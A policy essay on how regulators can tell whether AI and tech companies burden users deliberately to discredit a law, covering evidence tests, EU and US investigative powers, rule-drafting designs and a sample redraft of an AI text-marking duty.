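Several tests can help a regulator narrow down why, for example, a chatbot company prints its AI notice above every reply when the law requires only one per conversation.

If the company's rivals print the notice only once, the company could probably have done so too. A rival may have simpler software, though, or may be taking a legal risk that nobody has noticed. The same uncertainty complicates any comparison between OpenAI's watermark and Anthropic's. A burden that every company imposes may still be avoidable. Google and Meta may both have given up political adverts because the rules were unworkable, or because both preferred not to change how they target adverts.

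Comparing one company's conduct across countries or products is most useful for testing the engineering explanation. If the chatbot company shows a single notice in another country with a similar law, its software can evidently do so, but the company may still fear higher fines in the first country. The release of Siri AI on Macs showed that the DMA very probably caused the delay on iPhones, but not why Apple responded to the law that way.

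Engineers can tell the regulator whether a less burdensome design was feasible. That design must also have been lawful, and a company may not know how the regulator interprets an unclear rule. If a company shows users seven notices, the regulator can confirm in writing that one is enough. A company that added the other six out of caution can then drop them. If it keeps them, a badly drafted rule and fear of fines no longer explain its choice very well, though the cost of changing the software still might.

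Timing can be revealing, as when Facebook blocked Australian news a week before the final vote on a bill it opposed. But a law's deadline gives every company a reason to act on the same day. DoorDash and Uber Eats changed their apps on the day New York began enforcing its pay rule, and that timing alone reveals little about their aims. A burden is more suspicious if it appears months before the duty applies, during a public consultation, and disappears once lawmakers give way, though the concession may have removed a real cost.

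The regulator can also compare what the company tells users with the text of the law. The claim "Required by law" is false for six of the seven notices, but the staff who wrote them may have believed it.

Internal documents can show which designs a company considered and why it rejected them. The emails about Facebook's Australian block and the Apple documents in the Epic case revealed aims that outsiders could otherwise only have guessed. Such evidence can also count against the theory that a company wanted to discredit a rule, as Apple's documents did by suggesting that it wanted to protect its commission. But one employee's angry email does not establish why the company acted, and well-advised executives may put nothing in writing.

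### How much should each sign count?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the signs can differ in strength. In this example, 2,000 companies comply with a rule in ways that annoy users. Of these, 200 (10 per cent) are trying to sabotage the rule by turning users against it, and the other 1,800 have innocent reasons.

A design that exceeds the legal duty appears at 90 per cent of the saboteurs and 50 per cent of the others. The regulator also searches for an internal memo that seems to describe the design as a way to make users resent the rule. It finds one at 30 per cent of the saboteurs and 1 per cent of the others, where it might be a bad joke or a proposal that managers rejected.

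| Companies | Saboteurs | Others | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Design exceeds the duty | 180 | 900 | 17% |
| Design exceeds the duty, and the regulator finds a memo | 54 | 9 | 86% |
| Design exceeds the duty, but the regulator finds no memo | 126 | 891 | 12% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers. It multiplies the odds of sabotage by how many times more common a sign is among saboteurs than among other companies:

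- The odds start at 1 to 9.
- The excessive design is 1.8 times as common among saboteurs (90 ÷ 50), which moves the odds to 1 to 5.
- The memo is 30 times as common (30 ÷ 1), which moves them to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent.

Over-compliance alone is weak evidence of sabotage, because cautious companies do it too. A regulator that accused every company with an excessive design would be wrong five times out of six. The memo by itself would raise the chance of sabotage from 10 to 77 per cent, so access to documents matters most. But finding no memo does little to clear a company, since most saboteurs in the example leave none.

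The result depends heavily on how rarely innocent companies have such a memo. If 5 per cent of them did, instead of 1 per cent, the probability of sabotage would fall from 86 per cent to 55 per cent. Many innocent companies have emails complaining about regulation, so the regulator should give weight only to documents that link the design choice to users' resentment.

The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that among companies with the same motive, those with an excessive design are no more likely than the rest to have a memo. But a company that over-complies out of caution might produce more paperwork about the rule, including more that looks bad out of context. The memo would then be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

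### Can EU regulators get the documents?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose AI models under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, and to fine them for misleading answers. The Commission can therefore ask a company why it chose a design and give the answer more weight than a press release.

The Commission's AI Office has further powers over chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms. *Article 75a* of the EU AI Act, added in July 2026, allows the Office's officials to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to keep documents and can appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to answer a binding request or submit to an inspection faces recurring penalties of up to 5 per cent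 of its average daily turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

These powers exist to find breaches of the AI Act, which is a problem when the suspected sabotage is lawful. Article 91 covers information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Under Article 75a, the AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance before it opens an investigation, though it can use many of its powers earlier. If the Act allows seven notices, the company could argue that the regulator has no authority to ask why it chose seven. A decisive memo may also be in California, where EU inspectors cannot carry out inspections, though they can request a copy.

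On 1 September the Commission said it had begun using its new powers, sending information requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It prefers to start with a technical discussion with the company, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That may resolve honest confusion quickly, but it is unlikely to produce an incriminating memo. Christoph also thinks the AI Office is badly understaffed for its duties.

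Employees can give regulators evidence that officials wouldn't know to request. People who work with AI providers can send documents anonymously to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, EU law did not automatically protect them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

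EU whistleblower law might cover some lawful sabotage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines breaches to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of a rule. A chatbot arguably does that if it repeats the notice that it is an AI until users stop reading it. If the notice only annoys users, the rule's purpose may not be defeated, because they still learn that they are talking to an AI. Protection also varies by country. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) found that several member states had left this kind of breach out of their national laws.

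### What can American states find out?

State laws on advanced AI deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as an AI helping to kill more than 50 people or causing more than $1bn of damage. The table summarises the main sources of evidence, based on LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* for California, DWT for New York, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini for Illinois and Connecticut.

| State law | Possible source of evidence | Status |
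|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Protected reports from employees | Signed September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unredacted safety documents, which developers must keep for five years | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Protected reports from employees; annual independent audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Protected reports from employees | Ban on retaliation since 1 October 2026 |

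Whistleblower laws would rarely expose an attempt to discredit a rule. California protects an employee who reports a lawful but deliberately annoying design only if she reasonably believes that the design breaks the law. An employee whose job involves managing serious safety incidents is also protected if she reasonably believes that it creates a catastrophic danger. The protection excludes contractors, and the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though employees can also sue.

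California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might help in one case, where a developer falsely tells users that it has to refuse harmless chemistry questions to prevent a catastrophe. That statement could break the law, in which case an employee who reported it would be protected.

New York's bill included whistleblower protection and independent audits until lawmakers removed both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois will be the first state to require audits. Its auditors will see unredacted material, but they will check whether the developer follows its safety plan, not whether it burdens users unnecessarily. Auditors can also miss burdensome designs, as they did with Meta's feeds.

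Congress could still replace these laws. A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In December, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### What if the cost is real?

The main objection to looking for sabotage is that a suspicious regulator may stop listening to companies. Companies exaggerate, but they are often the first to discover that a rule is expensive or unclear.

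When European Union lawmakers amended the AI Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they admitted that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". They rewrote one definition because it was too unclear for companies to apply. They also relaxed a duty to ensure that staff understood AI, partly because it burdened smaller companies. Consultations with companies and others had helped to reveal these problems. If officials had treated the complaints as sabotage, they might have left the mistakes in place.

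Looking for bad motives can also penalize companies for criticizing a rule. A company that campaigns against a rule will look more suspicious than one that stays silent, even if both use the same design for the same innocent reason. Once staff know that an email criticizing a rule could count against the company, they may stop recording what they think the rule costs, and the regulator would lose information it needs. Officials can also abuse such suspicions, as the White House's attack on Amazon's reported plan to display tariff costs suggests.

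Procedural rights reduce this danger but don't remove it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must give the developer of a general-purpose model at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and access to the documents behind them, before fining the company. But these rights apply only in formal proceedings, so they don't help a company whose complaints officials quietly ignore.

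### Was the burden avoidable?

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by using an effect-based test, which asks what the company did to users instead of what it wanted. For the chatbot, the regulator would work through four questions:

- What does the law require? One notice per conversation.
- What do users get? Seven.
- Could the company have used a less burdensome design that was just as lawful? Rivals print one notice, and the regulator confirms that this is enough.
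- Would the change have cost more than it was reasonable to expect? The company can present its engineering costs.

If the six extra notices were avoidable, the regulator can say so publicly and ask the company to remove them without accusing anyone of sabotage. This reassures a company that added the notices out of caution, and it means a hostile company can no longer claim that the rule requires them. Users get the same relief in both cases, whereas under a test based on intent they would have to put up with the notices until someone found evidence of the company's motive, such as an internal memo.

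The test can also go against the regulator. If no easier method would comply, as with the identity check described earlier, the burden comes from the law itself, and lawmakers should decide whether the benefit justifies that burden.

What Anthropic's executives thought of the AI Act also doesn't affect the open questions about the company's watermark, such as whether marking text only in the EU would be lawful. The regulator is better placed than Anthropic to answer that question.

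The test is difficult to apply. A design may look obvious only after a competitor has spent a year building it, so the regulator should judge a company by what it could reasonably have known at the time. A design that is cheap for Google may be expensive for a company with ten employees. Product withdrawals are harder to assess because the regulator would have to compare a missing product with one that nobody has built. Officials may also start designing interfaces themselves, which they may do badly.

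Motive still matters once a regulator has established that a company broke the law, because deliberate violations deserve heavier penalties than honest mistakes. The breach also gives the regulator a much stronger legal claim to the company's documents.

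## Which rule designs resist the tactic?

Rules resist strategic compliance best when they leave a company little choice about what its users notice. Lawmakers can place the duty where users never see it or, if users have to see something, set a maximum as well as a minimum for what is shown. Drafting can't change what a company wants or reliably stop it from withdrawing a product. But the tactic also depends on formal compliance, a burden that users notice and the company could have avoided, and a rule to blame, and lawmakers can weaken each of these conditions.

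Nobody appears to have compared differently drafted AI rules to see which ones users resent. The case for each design therefore rests partly on evidence from other fields and partly on reasoning.

### Keep the duty out of users' sight

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on developers of the most advanced models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500m have extra duties. The text of the Californian law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation. Its main requirements are:

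- A large developer must publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
- A developer must publish a transparency report with each new model.
- A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

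The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but allows only 72 hours for ordinary incident reports. Fines can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

People using a chatbot for everyday tasks won't notice any of this. To annoy users, a developer would probably have to delay a model and blame the paperwork. That would be a poor excuse under SB 53, because the developer can publish the transparency report on the day it releases the model, without waiting for approval. It can also put the information in its system card, the technical document that large developers already publish with new models. New York requires a disclosure statement before release, but this mostly lists names, addresses and owners.

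The best evidence for this design is Cabral and Hoxby's finding that American property taxes tend to be higher where homeowners see them less, though a tax bill is very different from an AI safety duty.

The same finding reveals a drawback of hidden duties, because voters can't easily judge a burden they don't see. They may also achieve too little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

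Some duties work only if users notice them. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators of chatbots that people use for company to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user "at least every three hours" to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

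Like the invented statute, SB 243 sets a minimum but no maximum. A 15-year-old who chats for an hour might never see the break reminder. An operator could also show it every three minutes, about 20 times in that hour, without breaking this part of the law.

The legislature reduced the number of people who get reminders. The California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that required a notice to every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. New York's law on companion chatbots still requires notices on that schedule, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. A narrower requirement annoys fewer people, but it doesn't reach adults who have become confused about what they are talking to or children whose age the operator doesn't know.

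### Prescribe what users see

If a rule requires companies to show users a notice, the regulator can write the notice. A law could require every chatbot to show the words "You are talking to an AI" once, in a standard size, with a standard spoken version for voice assistants. Companies would then have no reason to write a longer notice out of caution, and a hostile company would have less room to design an irritating one.

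The regulator should test the notice before making it compulsory. It could show several versions to a few hundred people, then ask whether they understood that they were talking to an AI, how much the notice bothered them and what they thought the law required. If people understand a small line of text as well as a pop-up, the regulator would create an avoidable burden by requiring the pop-up.

The consent-banner experiments showed that the design of a screen changes what people do. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the DMA, reports that when the largest platforms had to ask before combining people's data, more than 45 per cent of users refused on some platforms, and up to 90 per cent refused on some consent screens. Commission staff plan to use behavioural evidence to check whether the screens are neutral.

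These figures don't show that a government's screen would work better than a company's, because the platforms designed the screens and the Commission reviewed them. They also don't show whom users blamed for the interruption.

Standard notices can become outdated. A line of text that suits a phone may make no sense on smart glasses, and a regulator may take years to change it. Companies that know their users well might have designed something better. One compromise is to let a company use its own notice if it can show that people understand it as well as the standard one and find it no more annoying.

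### Forbid companies to make the service worse

An anti-circumvention clause forbids a company from defeating a law's purpose through design, contracts or degraded service. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, forbids a gatekeeper from degrading a service for people who use their rights under the law. The gatekeeper also may not make those rights "unduly difficult" to use, for example by presenting choices unfairly or using a manipulative screen design. Article 13 also forbids a company from splitting up its services to avoid becoming a gatekeeper, as quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention*.

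If Apple slowed down an iPhone in the EU because its owner had installed a rival app store, it would very probably break Article 13. A company that obeys the letter of a duty but punishes people for relying on it is therefore not complying lawfully.

However, the clause protects only people who exercise a right or choice, and a chatbot user who sees seven notices has not exercised either. An AI law would need broader wording, such as "A provider must not burden users more than compliance reasonably requires." This would write the avoidable-burden test into the law itself.

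There is little evidence of what Article 13 has achieved. In the Commission's review, some respondents credited the DMA with improving misleading consent screens. Others thought enforcement was too slow or weak, and complained of "malicious and/or formalistic compliance tactics". The best-documented change involves Meta, which had offered Facebook and Instagram users a choice between letting it combine their data and paying for a subscription. In April 2025 the Commission found that this broke Article 5(2), the DMA's rule on combining data. Meta also offered a free version with less personalised adverts from the end of January 2026, almost two years after the rule began to apply.

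The Commission won that change with a specific duty, so it is weak evidence of what a general ban on degraded service can do alone. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, compare the problem to the arcade game in which one mole is hit and another appears. The DMA does make repeated breaches risky. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, three non-compliance decisions within eight years count as systematic non-compliance. If the gatekeeper has also maintained or strengthened its position, the Commission can order changes to its business and temporarily ban some acquisitions.

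The main drawback of such a clause is uncertainty. Companies change their products constantly, and a regulator would have to show that a slower or less capable version was a reaction to the rule and that a better lawful version was feasible. A cautious company might put off harmless changes in case they looked like punishment.

### Write exemptions that engineers can apply

Many avoidable burdens arise because companies can't tell whether an exemption covers them. Under SB 243, a company doesn't have to give the general notice if a reasonable person would know that the chatbot isn't human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law firm suggests that companies may want to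 give the notice even if they think most people don't need it. The exemption for light editing in Article 50 of the AI Act caused a similar problem for text watermarks.

A better exemption depends on facts that software can check, such as the length of a text or the button the user pressed. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Lawmakers could apply the same criteria to every exemption.

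The regulator can go further by publishing a safe harbour, a design it has tested and accepts as lawful. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this on a small scale by accepting a system card in place of a separate transparency report. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content does so for marking that content. More than 180 interested parties contributed to the code, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

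Smaller companies may find working software more useful than a long code of rules. Kollnig wants regulators to publish technical specifications, pictures of acceptable screens and sample code. The EU provided pictures and sample code for its cookie rules after 2009, but failed to maintain them and dropped them after the GDPR arrived.

Consent banners give this design some support. Dimova and colleagues found that official guidance was associated with more reject options, though it may not have caused them. If a free tool could spread poor banners, a free official tool might also spread good ones.

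A safe harbour can preserve a poor solution, since companies have little reason to try anything else. Large companies may also shape it to suit products they already have, much as the employers Edelman studied shaped the meaning of civil-rights law. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) criticises Article 50(2) for treating detecting AI content as a technical problem with a uniform fix. It proposes a permanent forum, led by a regulator, in which developers, platforms and others would have to revisit their decisions as problems change. The EU code includes only an optional taskforce.

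### Set a maximum as well as a minimum

The simplest remedy for the chatbot's six extra notices is a law that requires exactly one notice per conversation. A company that printed seven could no longer claim to be complying. A cautious company would also benefit, because it could stop at one without worrying that a court might require more.

However, a strict maximum can prevent useful warnings. Suppose a user begins to believe that a companion chatbot is her dead brother. The company may have good reason to remind her several times that it is software. The maximum should therefore apply only to reminders that the company attributes to the rule. The company could show extra reminders, but it could not tell her that the law required them.

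Both versions of the EU's proposed cookie reform would set a maximum of this sort by making websites wait months after a refusal before asking again. Neither version is law yet, so nobody knows how well either would work, and the case for a maximum on AI notices rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

### Explain the rule and review the burden

A company can blame a rule more easily if its users have never heard the regulator's account. Kollnig argues that European data protection authorities left a gap in public knowledge, and that groups with strong interests of their own filled it. The authorities mostly publish long legal texts, which are more useful to courts than to software developers.

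For a chatbot notice, the regulator needs to publish only a short page that explains what the law requires and what it leaves to the company. A user who sees seven notices could then find out in a minute that the law requires only one. Companies could link to the page from the notice.

There is little direct evidence that this would work, since the layoffs experiment didn't test what happens when someone disputes an explanation. Most users will never visit a regulator's website. Officials also have an interest in defending their own rules, so an explanation that leaves out a real drawback of a rule would deserve no more trust than a company's complaint.

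The regulator should therefore also measure the burden and publish the results at fixed dates. The Commission must review the DMA, including its effect on users, every three years, and the next review is due in 2029. California's Department of Technology must make its recommendations by 1 January 2027 and then every year. New York's new AI office must report annually from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law. Neither state requires officials to measure how much of users' time the law takes or how much it annoys them, which is understandable for duties that users don't see, but such measurement is more important for a law like SB 243.

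A review scheduled in advance gives a company a predictable chance to present evidence against a rule, so it has less reason to mobilise its users. But it also gives a hostile company a deadline for making those users angry. The regulator can reduce this risk by measuring the burden the rule requires separately from any burden companies add. In the chatbot case, lawmakers would then know that the law did not require six-sevenths of the notices.

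### Is it possible to have a rule that is neither too precise nor too vague?

Each of these designs involves the same trade-off. Precise rules encourage the creative compliance that McBarnet described, while vague ones lead cautious companies to over-comply.

Lawmakers can choose between a precise rule and a flexible one by comparing the harm of requiring too little with the harm of requiring too much. If a chatbot shows too few notices, a few people may be misled, and if it shows too many, everyone is annoyed. A precise rule suits this duty because the acceptable range is easy to describe. A flexible rule suits safety tests better, because a developer that ran only the tests on an official list might miss a new danger, while an unnecessary test has little effect on users. This helps to explain why SB 53 is precise about which developers it covers but lets them decide much of what goes into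 their safety frameworks, although this also allows a developer to write a weak framework.

Vague safety duties can still burden users, for example if a developer trains its model to refuse ordinary chemistry questions. A regulator could reduce this burden by publishing examples of questions the model may answer, but not in enough detail to help someone get around the safeguards.

The law could combine precision with a broad principle by offering a precise safe harbour to companies that want certainty and applying a general ban on unnecessary burdens to everyone else. This works only if the regulator can't use the general ban against a company that followed the official safe-harbour design. If a company finds a way to exploit the design, the regulator should change it for the future and give everyone time to adapt. Companies might still exploit the loophole until the change takes effect,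 but honest ones would not have to over-comply to protect themselves.

### Can a law stop companies from blaming it?

In the United States, a law generally can't stop a company from truthfully telling customers that a rule raised its costs. The leading example is *BellSouth Tele Inc v. Farris et al* (2008), a federal appeals court decision from the Sixth Circuit about a Kentucky phone tax.

In 2005 Kentucky put a 1.3 per cent tax on telecommunications companies' revenues. It let them raise prices to cover the tax but barred them from listing it separately on customers' bills. BellSouth and AT&T sued. Kentucky said it wanted to keep customers from thinking they owed the tax themselves. The judges found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the law, because the companies could say whatever they liked about the tax in advertisements and letters, and Kentucky allowed or even required separate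 lines for other taxes. They suspected that legislators wanted to avoid blame for the tax, and struck down the ban.

One of the three judges, Martha Craig Daughtrey, disagreed. She argued that listing a tax among a customer's charges falsely suggests that the customer owes it, and that the state could therefore forbid the practice. Her argument shows how a true statement can mislead people because of where it appears on a bill, as it might on a chatbot's screen.

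A second appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, followed the Kentucky decision in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman* (2025). Maryland had taxed large companies' revenue from digital advertising and forbidden them to pass on the cost through a "separate fee, surcharge, or line-item". The state conceded that companies could raise prices by the full amount, put the figure in a footnote or attach a page of complaints to the invoice. The judges concluded that the provision restricted only speech and unanimously struck it down. They wrote that states "may not forbid regulated parties to talk about their regulations" unless the restriction survives First Amendment review.

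States still have several options. The Sixth Circuit suggested enforcing existing laws against deception, requiring a disclaimer, and making companies pay the legal costs of customers who successfully challenge a misleading charge. It also upheld a separate ban on collecting the tax directly from customers, because the ban regulated conduct rather than speech. An article on the legal commentary site JD Supra concludes from this case and another that states can't prohibit such charges on bills but can regulate when and how companies apply them.

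American phone companies have also charged "regulatory recovery fees" to cover the cost of government requirements. A consumer group asked the federal telecoms regulator, the FCC, to ban the fees because they looked like official charges, RCR Wireless reported. The FCC did not ban them, but it concluded in 2005 that a company misleads customers if it implies that the government imposed a charge that the company chose to add. An appeals court later vacated the FCC's order on other grounds.

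The same distinction would apply to the chatbot. A state could act against the words "required by law" on the six notices where they are false, but it probably couldn't ban them on the one notice that the law does require. It probably couldn't ban a name like DoorDash's "regulatory response fee" either, since Seattle's law did raise the company's costs, but it might require DoorDash to add that the company set the amount itself.

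Requiring a disclaimer carries its own legal risk, because the First Amendment also limits what a state can force a company to say. American courts more readily accept requirements to state plain facts than requirements to express an opinion. DoorDash and Uber's remaining claim against New York's tipping rule concerns this issue. A strict maximum on notices could also face a challenge, since a notice is speech. A state would face less legal risk if it targeted false claims about the law and regulated conduct such as delays and charges.

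### What can any design do about withdrawal?

Rules about a product's interface or service quality no longer apply once a company leaves the market. Governments can rarely force a company to stay, and usually shouldn't, because it may have an honest reason to drop a product that has become unprofitable or risky. In the United States, a company that leaves can also truthfully tell its customers why.

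Lawmakers can make withdrawal less attractive by keeping compliance cheap. A developer that could satisfy a labelling rule with free official software would find it hard to explain why it had to leave. It would also lose customers to any rivals that stayed, so the rule should apply equally to all developers.

Part of Apple's dispute with the Commission was over time. A law could let a company launch a new product under temporary safeguards and require full compliance by a deadline fixed in advance. This would weaken the excuse for withholding the product. But under a competition law it could also give the company the head start that the law was meant to prevent, which is why the Commission objected to Apple's 18 months. A short transition carries less risk under a labelling rule, which gives nobody such an advantage.

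A regulator can also publish the alternatives it offered and, with the company's consent, those the company proposed, so that the public could see whether there was a feasible way to comply. Governments can protect themselves by not relying on a single platform to reach people in an emergency. These measures would not have made Meta pay for news in Canada, but they might have made Facebook's block less powerful in Australia.

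### How could lawmakers redraft a duty to mark AI text?

Suppose a country's first draft contains these two sentences: "Providers must clearly identify text generated by AI. This duty does not apply to minor assistance." A hostile company could put a large label above every paragraph and add "required by law". A cautious company might do much the same, because it wouldn't know what counts as clear identification or minor assistance.

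A redraft could have six parts:

1. **Duty:** A provider must put an invisible, machine-readable mark in any reply longer than 200 tokens if the user's account is registered in the country.
2. **Exemptions:** The duty does not cover computer code or text produced with a "Proofread" or "Translate" button. Proofread text is exempt only if at least 90 per cent of its words come from the user's original.
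3. **Safe harbour:** A provider complies if it uses the regulator's free, tested software correctly.
4. **Maximum:** The duty requires no visible label, charge, delay or loss of features. A provider must not tell users that it does.
5. **Explanation:** The provider must link to a short official page explaining what the mark means and which texts are exempt.
6. **Review:** After 18 months, the regulator must publish how often the mark fails, how many people report false accusations and what users think the law requires.

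Suppose Maria pastes in a 1,000-word essay and presses "Proofread". The software replaces ten words, so 99 per cent of the result is hers and it needs no mark. If the software also adds a 300-word ending, her share falls to about 76 per cent, and it must produce the text again with the mark, which takes a little longer. An engineer can program this test without deciding what "minor assistance" means.

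The redraft gives a hostile company far less opportunity to discredit the law through the way it complies. The company could still criticise the law and use visible labels for its own reasons, but it couldn't truthfully blame the law for those labels.

The rule's precision creates loopholes, though. A student could ask a chatbot for an essay in English and then press "Translate" to get an unmarked version in Portuguese. The provider could check the English text for its own mark before translating it, but might not recognise a rival's. A provider might also split a long answer into several short replies, so the regulator's software should count consecutive replies together. Unmarked text could still reach readers in the country from accounts registered abroad.

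To close these gaps, lawmakers would have to require more text to be marked or give duties to more people. China's rules, for example, also give marking and labelling duties to platforms and end users, as Verfassungsblog notes. That could catch more unmarked text, but it would put more of the burden on ordinary people. The redraft would miss some text, but most users would hardly notice the rule.

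Even then, some of the burden would remain, because an employer might still distrust marked text that someone wrote with reasonable help from AI. The official page could explain that the mark doesn't prove who had the ideas, but no wording in a marking rule can make the employer believe it.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Condition it removes or weakens | Evidence or reasoning? | Main cost |
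|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that users never see | Visible cost | Evidence from taxes; reasoning for AI | Less public scrutiny; unsuitable for warnings |
| Standard notice, tested on users | Avoidable burden | Evidence that design changes behaviour; reasoning about blame | Can become outdated |
| Ban on degraded service | Formal compliance | Mostly reasoning; thin record under the DMA | Uncertainty about ordinary product changes |
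| Clear exemptions and a safe harbour | Avoidable burden caused by caution | Some evidence from consent banners; reasoning for AI | Loopholes; may preserve a poor design |
| Maximum as well as minimum | Formal compliance and avoidable burden | Reasoning | May discourage useful warnings |
| Official explanation and fixed reviews | Blame on the rule | Reasoning | Few people may read it; officials may be biased |
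| Ban on false claims about the law | Blame on the rule | Court decisions on its legality; reasoning about its effect | Does not cover true but one-sided complaints |
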